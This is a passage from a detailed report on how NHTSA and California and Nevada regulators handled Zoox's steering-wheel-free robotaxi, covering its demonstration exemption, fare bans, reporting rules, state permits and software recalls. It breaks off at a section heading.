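The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the program to be mandatory because it did not think companies should operate unproven technology on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. Its objection applies at least as well to the arrangement that survived, because AVEP does not cover companies like Waymo that use compliant cars.

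NHTSA said it was already meeting AV STEP's goals in other ways, such as the April 2025 expansion of AVEP. This claim holds for access for US-built vehicles, but not for the independent assessments or public reporting. Withdrawing AV STEP also ended the plan to allow some commercial service under section 30114(a).

### The permanent rule and other US-built vehicles

The government's regulatory agenda lists the permanent rule as *Expansion of Temporary Exemption Program to Domestic Manufacturers for Research, Demonstrations, and Other Purposes* (RIN 2127-AM14). Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July 2026 that NHTSA was still developing a proposal, and the agency confirmed this in its notice of July 31. NHTSA had therefore not yet asked for comments on a draft, more than five years after the deputy administrator signed the Part 589 rule.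 Until NHTSA finishes the permanent rule, it can keep deciding applications one at a time, as it did with Zoox's.

The rule may also matter less as NHTSA revises the safety standards. In a news release about those revisions, NHTSA suggested that exemptions for individual vehicles might no longer be necessary once the work is complete. That could be true of a finished robotaxi that fails the current standards only because it lacks a pedal or mirror. An early prototype that has not met the crash standards would still need an exemption, unless its manufacturer qualified for the 2015 exception.

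It is unclear how many companies have used the new option. NHTSA called Zoox's exemption the first for American-built vehicles under the program. In the July 2026 notice, the agency wrote that it had "received and granted" requests for US-built vehicles with an ADS, but it cited only Zoox as an example. Sidley likewise referred to domestic "companies" without naming any. The requests NHTSA mentioned may all have come from Zoox, which must request separate permission for any vehicles beyond those in its original grant.

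From 2016 through the end of 2025, NHTSA also exempted more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS, over 110 of them in 2025. The vehicles belonged to more than 360 projects, which over 40 applicants ran in more than 130 cities.

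## What the August 2025 demonstration exemption allowed

On June 5, 2025, Zoox asked to run its robotaxis as a demonstration. It planned to offer rides to "a select, invited group of prospective riders", learn from their experience, and show the merits of a ride-hail service that uses a purpose-built car. The request covered vehicles from the 2024 and 2026 model years. Zoox said its robotaxis were already on the road in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It wanted to add Austin and Miami "eventually".

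Zoox asked for at least 52 weeks and said it might seek a different period later, for example if Congress or NHTSA changed the safety standards. It still maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith.

NHTSA granted the request on August 4, 60 days after Zoox made it, and announced the decision on August 6. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the agency describing the approval as an example of "simpler, faster exemption procedures". Sixty days was quick compared with the roughly 16 months Nuro waited for its commercial exemption, but NHTSA did not have to invite public comments this time. It had also been investigating Zoox's car for more than two years already, so a design it had never seen might take longer.

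NHTSA approved the three existing locations for one year and left out Austin and Miami. In the permission letter, it described a service for "members of the public", meaning anyone who was not an employee or agent of Zoox. The published conditions do not limit the number of riders or require an invitation, but they do require Zoox to operate as it described in its application. A service open to everyone might therefore have needed further approval, unless the application's unpublished attachments already covered it.

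### The ban on fares

Under condition 2 of the permission letter, Zoox could not use the cars to provide transportation on public roads "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". NHTSA gave three examples: fares that Zoox keeps, subscription fees for delivering goods, and delivery fees included in the price of goods. Zoox carries passengers, so the agency probably reused the delivery examples from its letters to other companies. The same condition prohibited Zoox from selling the cars, handing them over to someone else or licensing them for use without NHTSA's authorization. This had little effect on Zoox because it keeps its whole fleet.

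The ban covers only fares. NHTSA did not mention advertising or sponsorship, and its example of fares "retained by Zoox" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers a fare that goes entirely to someone else, such as a charity. In one respect, condition 2 is broader than Zoox's offer to take no revenue directly from customer fares through its app. If a hotel paid Zoox for each guest's ride, the guest would pay nothing in the app, but NHTSA could still reasonably have treated the hotel's payment as a fare.

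Zoox had also cited a 30-year-old NHTSA letter to support its argument that the statute leaves room for commercial activity. Womack (1995), then the agency's acting chief counsel, wrote it to the president of Green Motorworks, a company that wanted to import 12 City Bee electric cars. The company planned to lease them to BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, for a demonstration project, but NHTSA's import regulations prohibited leasing.

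NHTSA found that it could waive the ban on leasing. Womack reasoned that section 30114 "imposes no limitations on the agency's exemption authority". The statute did not require the ban, which NHTSA had adopted to stop importers from abusing the exemption.

The 1995 letter supports Zoox's view that NHTSA could have allowed fares, but it doesn't show that the agency had to. The statute, as NHTSA quoted it after a later amendment, allows exemptions "on terms the Secretary decides are necessary". That discretion let Womack drop a ban on leasing, and it also lets the agency ban fares. Leasing a dozen cars to a transit agency for a demonstration project is also very different from selling rides to the public. Still, NHTSA could have chosen different terms for Zoox's fleet without waiting for Congress.

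NHTSA (2025) had limited its April policy to "non-commercial purposes". Read literally, that might have excluded Zoox, which was demonstrating a service it intended to sell. The published conditions of the August letter contain no such general limit. The agency instead prohibited fares, which are much easier to check than a company's reasons for offering a ride.

### Which cars, which roads and what weather

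NHTSA exempted only the individual cars listed in Appendix A of the permission letter. Zoox needed separate permission to operate any other noncompliant car for research or demonstration, even an identical one. Each exempted car needed a seat belt at every seat and had to run a specified version of the driving software, or a later version with at least the same functionality.

The car has no steering wheel to hold a horn button, so NHTSA required a horn or other warning that the ADS or a remote assistant could sound at any time. The sound had to be audible from at least 200 feet away in normal conditions.

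Appendix B set out the permitted routes and areas. The maximum speeds were 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, and the cars could not exceed the posted limit. These speeds effectively ruled out freeways.

The cars also had to stay off the road in bad weather, which the letter defines at some length:

- heavy rain, snow, sleet, freezing rain or hail
- heavy fog, haze or smoke (smoke would figure in one of Zoox's later recalls)
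- steady winds or repeated gusts above 25 mph
- pavement that is very wet, flooded or icy, or that large puddles, snow, sand, leaves or other debris obscure

Wind is the only condition with a numerical limit. The others, such as "heavy" rain or a "very wet" road, required a judgment that in practice Zoox would have made first.

NHTSA allowed a car to leave its approved route or conditions briefly if necessary to respond safely to an emergency or other unexpected event. Otherwise, a car caught in a sudden downpour would have violated the exemption before it could pull over. If a deviation put anyone at risk, Zoox had to report it as a safety incident.

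Zoox's own terms of service barred children under 8 from riding and required passengers under 18 to ride with someone over 18.

Zoox needed NHTSA's approval for any "change in operation". NHTSA told the company to interpret that term broadly, including changes to the routes, the operating conditions and the vehicle's capabilities. It also told Zoox to allow at least 45 days for a response to each request. A software update that let the car handle a new situation would have met the requirement for equal or better functionality, but it might still have changed the car's capabilities enough to need approval.

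### Remote staff and the first 50 cars

Nobody inside the robotaxi can steer or brake it, so several of the exemption's conditions cover people working remotely. NHTSA distinguished remote assistance, in which a person guides the automated driving system but leaves the driving to it, from remote driving, in which the person controls the car's movement.

The cars could operate only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive and ready to make each car stop, remain stopped or pull over. These assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", had to be Zoox employees. Zoox also had to monitor their performance and train them in passenger safety and emergency response.

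NHTSA allowed remote driving only for recovering or repositioning a car and for other short tasks in the field, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". Zoox also had to keep field staff available to go to any car, take control and move it somewhere safe. Without those staff, a robotaxi whose driving system failed in traffic would have had to wait for a tow truck, because a passing driver or police officer can't get in and drive it away.

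At first, Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the listed cars at the same time. To lift that cap, it had to do three things:

1. Submit a report covering one full month of operation on public roads, including the mileage of each car.
2. Give NHTSA certain safety or performance figures for August, in line with data it had submitted before. The exact metrics are redacted.
3. Meet with NHTSA afterwards and "reasonably" consider any feedback.

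The first monthly report would have been due on September 15, but the exemption took effect on August 4, and it is unclear whether August counted as a full month or Zoox had to wait for September's figures.

The cap ended once Zoox had held the meeting and considered what it heard, without needing NHTSA's approval. The agency could still modify or suspend the exemption if it was concerned about the figures. The cap probably did not restrict Zoox much, since the company had certified only 64 purpose-built cars.

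### Labels, riders and the lost certification

NHTSA required a label or message inside and outside each car warning that the vehicle was exempt from applicable federal safety standards. Another label or message inside had to identify the car as a demonstration vehicle and tell passengers to fasten their seat belts. Zoox also had to tell members of the public about the demonstration and the exemption before they boarded. The published conditions did not require Zoox to explain which standards the car failed to meet or what equipment it lacked.

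Zoox also had to remove or cover the old compliance statements on the cars. It had made a similar statement in December 2024, when it told the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for passenger service, that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable" federal standards. The statement supported Zoox's request to be excused from inspecting equipment the car lacks, including wipers and mirrors, and the commission agreed.

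On August 14, ten days after the exemption, Zoox (2025) sent the commission an updated request that cited the federal exemption instead of the certification. It noted that California excuses autonomous vehicles from such equipment if they otherwise comply with applicable federal regulations, and argued that the robotaxi did. This argument is fair if operating lawfully under an exemption counts as compliance, but it differs from Zoox's claim eight months earlier that the car met every applicable standard.

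### What Zoox had to report

NHTSA asked for much more information than it would receive about a compliant car. The main deadlines in the letter were as follows.

| What Zoox had to report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes, other risky contact, and injuries | One business day |
| Traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, cars that staff had to recover from a travel lane, and cars stuck in a lane for more than two minutes without outside help | Five business days |
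| Crashes or injuries abroad involving the same or substantially similar vehicles or equipment | 72 hours |
| Unplanned disengagements of the ADS, system failures, unplanned human input, lost connections, hard braking or acceleration, and each car's mileage | The 15th of the following month |
| Safety reports sent to state or local permitting authorities | Five business days after Zoox submitted them |
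| The status of every exempted vehicle | August 4 each year |

Some of the monthly reporting thresholds were low. NHTSA wanted a report whenever a car lost contact with the operations center for more than 15 seconds. It also wanted one whenever a car sped up or slowed down at more than 0.5 g or 95% of the maximum deceleration that the car or its driving system could achieve, whichever was lower. Half a g is a change of about 11 mph every second, enough to stop a car going 25 mph in a little over two seconds. A sharp stop for a pedestrian could exceed the threshold even if no one was at fault.

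"Unplanned input" included any confirmation or guidance that a remote assistant gave at a time or place not planned before the trip. With these entries and the mileage figures, NHTSA would have been able to tell how often the robotaxis needed human help, which is hard to judge from crash reports alone.

To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose that on Friday, September 12, 2025, a robotaxi touches another car at low speed in San Francisco. Nobody is hurt. The robotaxi then stops in its lane and cannot continue until a remote assistant helps it three minutes later.

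The contact is reportable even if it leaves no visible damage, because two cars touching in traffic creates a risk of damage or injury. NHTSA excluded only contact without such a risk, such as passengers getting in and out normally or someone deliberately touching a parked vehicle. Zoox would have to notify the agency by Monday, September 15, with a full description of what happened. As soon as practicable, it would then have to send:

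- whether the ADS was engaged before and during the contact, including any attempts to engage it
- any steps it expected to take to prevent a similar event
- video from cameras on or off the car that shows the whole event
- a list of other available video, and of annotated views showing how the car's sensors perceived the scene
- any police report, once Zoox had a copy

The blocked lane is a separate reportable event because the stop lasted longer than two minutes and the car needed outside help. Zoox would have until Friday, September 19 to report it, and could presumably describe both events in one notice. Zoox would have to provide the same information about the ADS and preventive steps, but video of the blockage only if NHTSA asked for it. If the car had waited for three minutes but could have driven on by itself, this category would not apply.

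Zoox would also have to include the remote assistant's help in the monthly report due on October 15, along with any hard braking and any attempt by the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe stop because it could not complete the trip. For each event, Zoox would have to give the time, location, weather, speed and software version, and keep time-stamped video of the views ahead and behind for at least four months.

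Zoox still had to follow NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system. If the contact met the order's criteria, Zoox had to file a report under the order as well, but it could send an advance copy of that report to meet the demonstration exemption's one-day deadline.

### What outsiders cannot check

NHTSA published the permission letter with parts blacked out and both appendices missing. It explained in a note that it had received a request to treat the material as confidential business information. The information is described on the first page as "claimed" confidential, so the redactions do not show that the agency had accepted the claim.

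The appendices listed the covered cars and the permitted roads. Without them, an outsider could not confirm that the exemption covered a particular car or street. NHTSA said that all Zoox's self-driving vehicles on public roads were operating under the exemption, but Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025) noted that it was unclear how many there were. A year later, Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) put the demonstration fleet at 105.

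The other redactions mostly concern remote operations and software. Condition 8 is entirely redacted, as are further limits on remote driving and part of the description of remote assistance. The published text does not give a maximum number of cars per remote assistant, though a redacted passage may contain one. That number would help outsiders judge whether an assistant could realistically be ready to stop every car. The required software version and the August metrics are also missing, and NHTSA withheld all the attachments to Zoox's request.

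A company understandably wants to keep details of its software and remote operations from competitors. It has less reason to hide which roads it uses, since anyone can see where the cars go, though Appendix B may also have included technical details.

The published letter also does not list the safety standards the car failed to meet. Section 30114(a) did not require a list, because it let NHTSA lift the ban on noncompliant vehicles as a whole. But neither the letter nor the published part of the request explains how the agency dealt with specific problems, such as the windshield glass its inspectors had questioned in 2024. NHTSA wrote that it had reviewed the application carefully and relied on the information Zoox provided. Outsiders cannot evaluate that review, and the letter does not require Zoox or the agency to publish the monthly reports that might have shown how the cars performed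 later.

### New cities and the end of the exemption

NHTSA does not appear to have published any amendment to the August letter allowing more cars, cities or time, but Zoox's later activities suggest that the agency gave further permission.

In March 2026 Zoox announced that it would begin testing robotaxis in Austin and Miami. Transport Topics reported that employees would ride first, then their friends and family, and eventually the public. The original exemption did not cover either city, and its limits on public roads applied no matter who was in the car. By July, Zoox had been testing in both cities for months, according to Smart Cities Dive, which also listed tests in six other places, including Los Angeles and Phoenix. Some of this testing may have used the company's converted Toyota Highlanders, which did not need an exemption. But Zoox would have needed new permission from NHTSA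 to run its purpose-built car on public roads in Austin or Miami.

In the same March announcement, Zoox promised larger service areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco, including Las Vegas's airport. It would have needed approval for these changes too, unless Appendix B already included the new roads. The fleet figures also suggest further permission, since 105 cars is well above the 64 that Zoox had certified by August 2025. However, NHTSA's original list may have included 2026 cars that Zoox had not yet finished building.

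The permission in the August letter was due to expire on August 4, 2026. Zoox then had 15 days to document that it had exported or destroyed the cars, or to certify that they would stay off public roads. NHTSA could deny future applications if Zoox did not provide acceptable proof.

The commercial exemption took effect on July 31, four days before the demonstration permission was due to end, as NHTSA recorded in the Federal Register. Axios reported that the exemption cleared the way for Zoox to convert the 105 demonstration cars to paid service.

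## Free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and the state permits behind them

Zoox opened its free robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas on September 10, 2025, five weeks after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption. San Francisco followed on November 18. The federal exemption and Zoox's state permits each prohibited fares, so Zoox could not charge riders in either city until both the federal and state bans were lifted.

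### From employees to the public

Zoox had been testing converted Toyota Highlanders in Las Vegas since 2019 and its purpose-built car since June 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox’s Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*. Employees rode first, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reported. By the summer of 2025, Zoox was also giving free rides from Resorts World, a casino hotel, to members of its early rider program. In September, it opened the rides to the general public.

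Riders in Las Vegas summoned a car with an app but could travel only between approved stops on and around the Strip. *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas* (Mathews, 2025) lists five of them: Resorts World, AREA15, New York-New York, Luxor and Topgolf. Zoox staff at the stops helped with pickups and drop-offs, according to *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

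Zoox launched 37 days after the exemption, but NHTSA had told it to allow 45 days for approval of any change. The original application therefore probably already covered a service open to everyone, unless NHTSA answered a separate request unusually fast.

Zoox had run test vehicles with safety drivers in San Francisco since 2017. It announced in November 2024 that it would start testing the robotaxi itself in the SoMa neighborhood, and friends and family of employees were riding by late October 2025, according to GrowSF's *Zoox Launches Select Passenger Rides in San Francisco* (2025). Zoox had opened a public waitlist on the day of the Las Vegas launch. On November 18, it began inviting people on the list to ride for free and share feedback through its early rider program, Zoox Explorers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025).

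San Francisco riders had more choice of destination than those in Las Vegas. The service covered most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, and ABC7 News' *Zoox autonomous taxis welcoming first riders in San Francisco* (2025) said riders could enter a street address or drop a pin on the map. But far fewer people could use it. Zoox would not disclose how many riders it would admit or how many were waiting, according to *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco*. The company hoped to drop the waitlist in 2026, but in late November of that year, Hall's *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (2026) still described the San Francisco service as an early rider program.

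When Zoox launched in Las Vegas, it had about 50 robotaxis across the two cities, most of them in Nevada. It still had about 50 in November. A spokesperson told Mathews that Zoox would expand to meet demand, but NHTSA initially let Zoox run no more than 50 at once, so demand may not have been the only limit. By August 2026, Zoox had built a little more than 100.

Zoox's mileage grew faster than its fleet. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) reported that Jesse Levinson, Zoox's chief technology officer, said on December 8, 2025, that the company had passed 1 million autonomous miles the week before. In August 2026, Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) put the robotaxi's total at more than 3 million miles on public roads. If both figures count the same kind of miles, Zoox drove about two-thirds of the total in the eight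 months between the two reports. By August, Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles and was providing about 500,000 trips a week.

Axios reported nearly 1 million riders, but five days earlier an Associated Press article in Fortune (2026) had given Zoox's figure as more than half a million people. Both could be correct if the larger number counts repeat riders once per trip. In that case, the smaller number better indicates how many different people had tried the car.

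### Austin and Miami

Zoox had tested in Austin and Miami but had not yet opened a public service in either city when NHTSA issued the commercial exemption. In July, Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox had named the two cities as the next to get public rides. Axios included both in its rider count, so some people had already ridden there, presumably employees and their guests.

Zoox's announcements about testing may not involve the robotaxi itself. The company had run a test fleet in Los Angeles since the spring of 2025, but its purpose-built car started driving in Santa Monica only in November 2026. Hall reported that only employees and their families and friends could ride then.

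### California's pilot and deployment permits

In California, the DMV decides whether a company may operate an autonomous vehicle on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it. A company must go to the DMV first.

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. Under regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver before moving to driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

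The CPUC runs a pilot program and a deployment program, each with one version for cars with a driver and another for driverless cars. Companies need a DMV testing permit for the pilot program, where they cannot charge passengers, and a DMV deployment permit for the deployment program. The decision that created the deployment program set the requirements for collecting fares, according to a CPUC staff letter about a Waymo filing (CPUC, 2026).

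Zoox received the first permit under the pilot program in December 2018. The permit required a backup driver and did not allow Zoox to charge passengers, but a company executive said Zoox expected to launch commercially toward the end of 2020 (Connecticut Public, 2018). Zoox could not use this permit for its robotaxi, which has no driver's seat. It applied for the driverless version of the permit in July 2023 and held it by the end of 2024.

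Zoox's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (CPUC, 2025) does not allow the company to accept "any monetary compensation" for rides in test vehicles. This restriction is broader than NHTSA's ban on fares because it clearly covers payment from someone other than the rider, such as a hotel.

The route to paid service is more formal. An applicant for a driverless deployment permit files an advice letter with the CPUC. Staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision dated September 4, describes this process and notes that the commissioners adopted resolutions for Waymo and Cruise in August 2023. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists deployment permits for Waymo but only pilot permits for Zoox.

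Moving from the pilot program to deployment would also change the rules on airports and registration. Driverless cars in the pilot program could not serve airports, so Zoox could not have offered free rides to San Francisco's airport even with NHTSA's approval. Deployment requires commercial registration because California defines a vehicle that carries passengers for pay as commercial. Zoox's cars used manufacturer plates, which the CPUC describes as intended for limited testing and demonstration. Zoox (2025) asked the commission to excuse the pilot fleet from commercial registration, and the CPUC agreed that February, for up to 12 months. Zoox will therefore need different plates as well as different permits before it can charge for rides in San Francisco.

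### Nevada's interim permit

The Nevada Transportation Authority issues the main permit for a robotaxi service in Nevada. *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, chapter 706B of the state's statutes, applies to businesses that connect passengers with fully autonomous vehicles for compensation. A permit holder may charge fares if it discloses its rates, offers each passenger an estimate beforehand and takes payment electronically. The vehicle must also comply with chapter 482A, a law on autonomous vehicles that Nevada's DMV administers.

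Zoox asked to run up to 100 cars in part of Clark County during its first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025), dated January 17. While that application was pending, the authority temporarily allowed Zoox to carry passengers. The authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated June 18, limited the company to 65 vehicles and to "free rides only". Nevada banned fares almost seven weeks before NHTSA did, while Zoox was still relying on its disputed self-certification.

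In August 2025 a spokeswoman for the authority told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the agency would issue the permit for paid rides once Zoox submitted several compliance items. The permit would let Zoox charge for rides and operate up to 100 vehicles.

A Zoox spokeswoman told the same newspaper that the federal exemption would not affect the company's plans for paid rides. That seems to conflict with the exemption's ban on fares. Zoox had planned to start charging by the end of 2025, but when it opened the Las Vegas service in September, it told Mathews only that paid rides would start after regulatory approval.

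The state permits stood as follows in late July 2026, just before the federal ban ended.

| Program | State approval needed | Fares allowed | Zoox's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California driverless pilot | DMV driverless testing permit and CPUC driverless pilot permit | No | Held both |
| California driverless deployment | DMV deployment permit and CPUC driverless deployment permit | Yes | Still needed both |
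| Nevada interim service | Temporary permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority | No | Received in June 2025 |
| Nevada paid service | Full permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority | Yes | Working with regulators on the requirements for paid rides |

### Inspecting equipment the car does not have

The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter carriers under General Order 157-E. Each vehicle must pass a 19-point inspection before it enters service and again every 12 months or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first. The inspection covers windshield wipers, rearview mirrors, the front seat adjustment, the horn, the speedometer, the muffler and the exhaust system, among other things. Zoox's car has a horn, though not in a steering wheel, and none of the other parts named here.

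Two related rules caused the same difficulty. One incorporates a state requirement that drivers report on parts such as the wipers and mirrors, and the other requires carriers to keep inspection records for three years.

Zoox applied to renew its pilot permit in September 2024. On December 16, five days before the renewal, CPUC staff told the company that it needed an exemption from all three rules. Zoox (2024) sent its request two days later. It argued that a duty to inspect a part applies only if the vehicle is required to have that part and has it. It also said that its daily manual checks, automatic inspections and continuous monitoring were functionally equivalent to what the rules required.

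The CPUC renewed the permit on December 21 and granted the exemption for up to 12 months. The permit does not mention Zoox's claim that the car was certified to the federal standards. The CPUC based the exemption on Zoox's promise to keep doing equivalent inspections.

Zoox discussed the matter with CPUC staff again on August 7, 2025, and a week later filed the updated request, which cited its new federal exemption. The argument about inspections was almost identical to the one in the earlier request. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, declared under penalty of perjury that not inspecting equipment the car does not have posed no safety risk.

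That is true almost by definition, since an inspector cannot find worn wipers on a car that has none. It is harder to say whether the car is safe without wipers, and Zoox was in effect asking the CPUC to leave that question to NHTSA.

The muffler requirement gives some support to Zoox's reading of the rules. Electric cars have no muffler, and Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* noted that Waymo was using electric Jaguars. Yet the CPUC wrote in its September 2026 proposal that only one autonomous vehicle company had ever requested an exemption from the inspection rules, and that company's car was purpose-built. The commission had evidently not required Waymo to request an exemption for cars without mufflers.

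The CPUC does not appear to have published a separate reply to the August request. In the proposal, CPUC Commissioner Matthew Baker wrote that Zoox had received exemptions from all three rules for its pilot service. No one had contested autonomous vehicle companies' exemptions, and the commission had observed no related safety problems. Baker proposed that companies should no longer need an exemption for missing equipment unless state or federal law requires one.

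The proposal comes close to adopting Zoox's argument, but it relies on federal law. Zoox could leave wipers and mirrors off the inspection list because NHTSA has exempted its car, and it might have to ask again if that exemption ended before the standards changed. The proposal would have no legal effect until the commissioners approved it, which they could do on October 8, 2026 at the earliest.

It would also remove an obstacle to paid service. Under the existing rules, CPUC staff can grant an exemption in the pilot program for 12 months and renew it once. In the deployment program, an exemption requires an order from the commission itself. So to charge fares, Zoox might have had to ask the commissioners to exempt its vehicles, which have no wipers.

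### How the federal and state limits combined

To offer free rides in San Francisco, Zoox needed an exemption from NHTSA, a DMV permit for driverless testing, and a CPUC permit to carry passengers. The DMV permit required a car that met the federal standards or had an exemption from them, and the CPUC permit required the DMV permit. If NHTSA had revoked the exemption, Zoox would have lost the basis for its DMV permit. If the DMV had then suspended that permit, Zoox's authority to carry passengers would have been suspended automatically.

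Zoox needed both federal and state permission to charge fares. If a passenger going from Luxor to AREA15 in September 2025 had offered to pay $10, Zoox would have had to refuse under both its federal exemption and its Nevada permit. If Nevada had issued the full permit the next day, the state would have allowed the fare, but NHTSA would still have prohibited it.

NHTSA's commercial exemption ended the federal ban on charging for rides on July 31, 2026, but in San Francisco, unlike in Las Vegas, the state permit still prohibited payment because it was a CPUC pilot permit. Zoox said it would begin charging in Las Vegas on August 10, according to Axios. In late November, Hall described only the Las Vegas service as paid.

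Nevada allowed Zoox 65 cars, but NHTSA initially capped it at 50 running at once across all its locations. The car can reach 75 mph, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, but federal rules limited it to 45 mph in Clark County.

### What the free rides gave Zoox, and what they cost

The free service let Zoox test its car with ordinary passengers before charging them. It had run both the invitation-only preview in Las Vegas and the Explorers program in San Francisco to get feedback. The two services also tested different kinds of pickup. In Las Vegas, fixed stops with staff nearby made pickups more predictable, while San Francisco's open zone required the car to find a safe place to stop near whatever address the rider chose.

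NHTSA received monthly reports on how the cars performed while carrying the public. Three million miles is enough to reveal recurring problems, such as sudden stops or frequent requests for remote help, but fatal crashes are too rare for that mileage to show much about the car's fatal crash rate.

Zoox has not reported how much it spent on free rides or how much fare revenue it gave up. Gerut reported that Levinson called the business "pretty expensive" in December 2025 and said it would not produce meaningful revenue for Amazon for at least several more years. In August 2026, Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to scale up the technology. Amazon bought Zoox for $1.2 billion in 2020.

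Those figures cover far more than the free rides, but they suggest that fares from about 100 cars would have made little difference to Zoox's finances. The delay in charging fares may have mattered more. Zoox had aimed to start charging by the end of 2025, but later expected to start in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year. Las Vegas rides stayed free until August, and Zoox still had no California permit to charge fares.

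## Recalls and crashes before the commercial decision

Zoox recalled its driving software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. It filed the last two recalls while carrying the public under the demonstration exemption, and the final one came three weeks before NHTSA allowed the company to charge fares.

All five recalls were for safety defects in how the automated driving system (ADS) drove. No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives, so NHTSA treats bad driving as a defect. The recall Zoox had risked in 2024 over its missing pedal and mirrors would instead have been for violating a standard.

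A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It then normally writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer for a free repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox explained that it had no owners or dealers to notify because it had never offered the equipment for sale. It fixed each fault with a software update, and in four of the five cases it had updated every car on public roads before it filed the report. Zoox called the recalls voluntary. NHTSA did not order them, but a company must report a defect once it decides that one exists.

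| Filed | Fault | Units | Vehicles | Update complete | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2025 | Unnecessary hard braking | 258 | Robotaxis and converted test cars | November 7, 2024 | Three |
| April 25, 2025 | Wrong prediction about a car edging out of a driveway | 270 | Robotaxis and converted test cars | April 17, 2025 | None |
| May 22, 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside the car | 270 | Robotaxis and converted test cars | May 21, 2025 | Minor |
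| December 22, 2025 | Unnecessary lane crossings near intersections | 332 | Robotaxis and converted test cars | December 19, 2025 | None |
| July 8, 2026 | Failure to detect heavy smoke | 105 | Robotaxis only | July 15, 2026 | None |

Zoox numbered these recalls 25-01 to 25-04 and 26-01, so the list probably has no gaps. The company did not break down the 2025 totals by vehicle type, but it had certified only 64 robotaxis by August 2025. At least three-quarters of the units in the first three recalls were therefore probably converted Toyota Highlanders.

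### Hard braking in the converted cars

On April 24, 2024, a converted test car in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist next to it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up fast behind another converted car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the car. Both cars had safety drivers.

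NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10. Zoox updated the converted cars in July and the robotaxis in November, but it did not agree that it had a defect to report. In the chronology it later gave NHTSA, Zoox said its preliminary view was that neither problem posed an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the harm was likely to be minor. It also said that neither problem had occurred on a robotaxi. It filed the recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position". The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) explained that the recall included robotaxis because some had run similar software.

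Zoox's chronology covers two crashes, but NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four, according to *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the agency's summary closing the investigation. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the criteria of the Standing General Order, NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, so it would not have appeared in the ordinary crash reports. The agency's figures indicate that it learned of that collision from Zoox.

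### Two robotaxi crashes in spring 2025

The next two recalls followed crashes involving the robotaxi itself, both before Zoox had any federal exemption. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas was approaching a passenger car that was edging toward its lane from a driveway. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. But the car had stopped to let it pass, and the two collided.

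Zoox stopped all driverless operations that day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described the error as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could cause a crash only above 40 mph. The company resumed service on slower roads after two days and everywhere else once it updated the software. The speed threshold later became relevant to the demonstration exemption because NHTSA allowed the robotaxis to exceed 40 mph only in Clark County.

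The crash happened in clear weather and within the conditions Zoox had designed the system for, according to a copy of Zoox's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a page on a website that tracks such filings.

A month later, on May 8, someone on an electric scooter ran into an empty, stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox found that at speeds below half a meter per second (about 1 mph), the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. The company suspended driverless operations again until it had installed an update on May 21.

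In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox mentioned a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. The company did not say whether that system sent an alert on May 8, or why the car began to move after an impact. This omission is significant because nobody inside a robotaxi can look out and stop it.

### Sixty-two lane crossings

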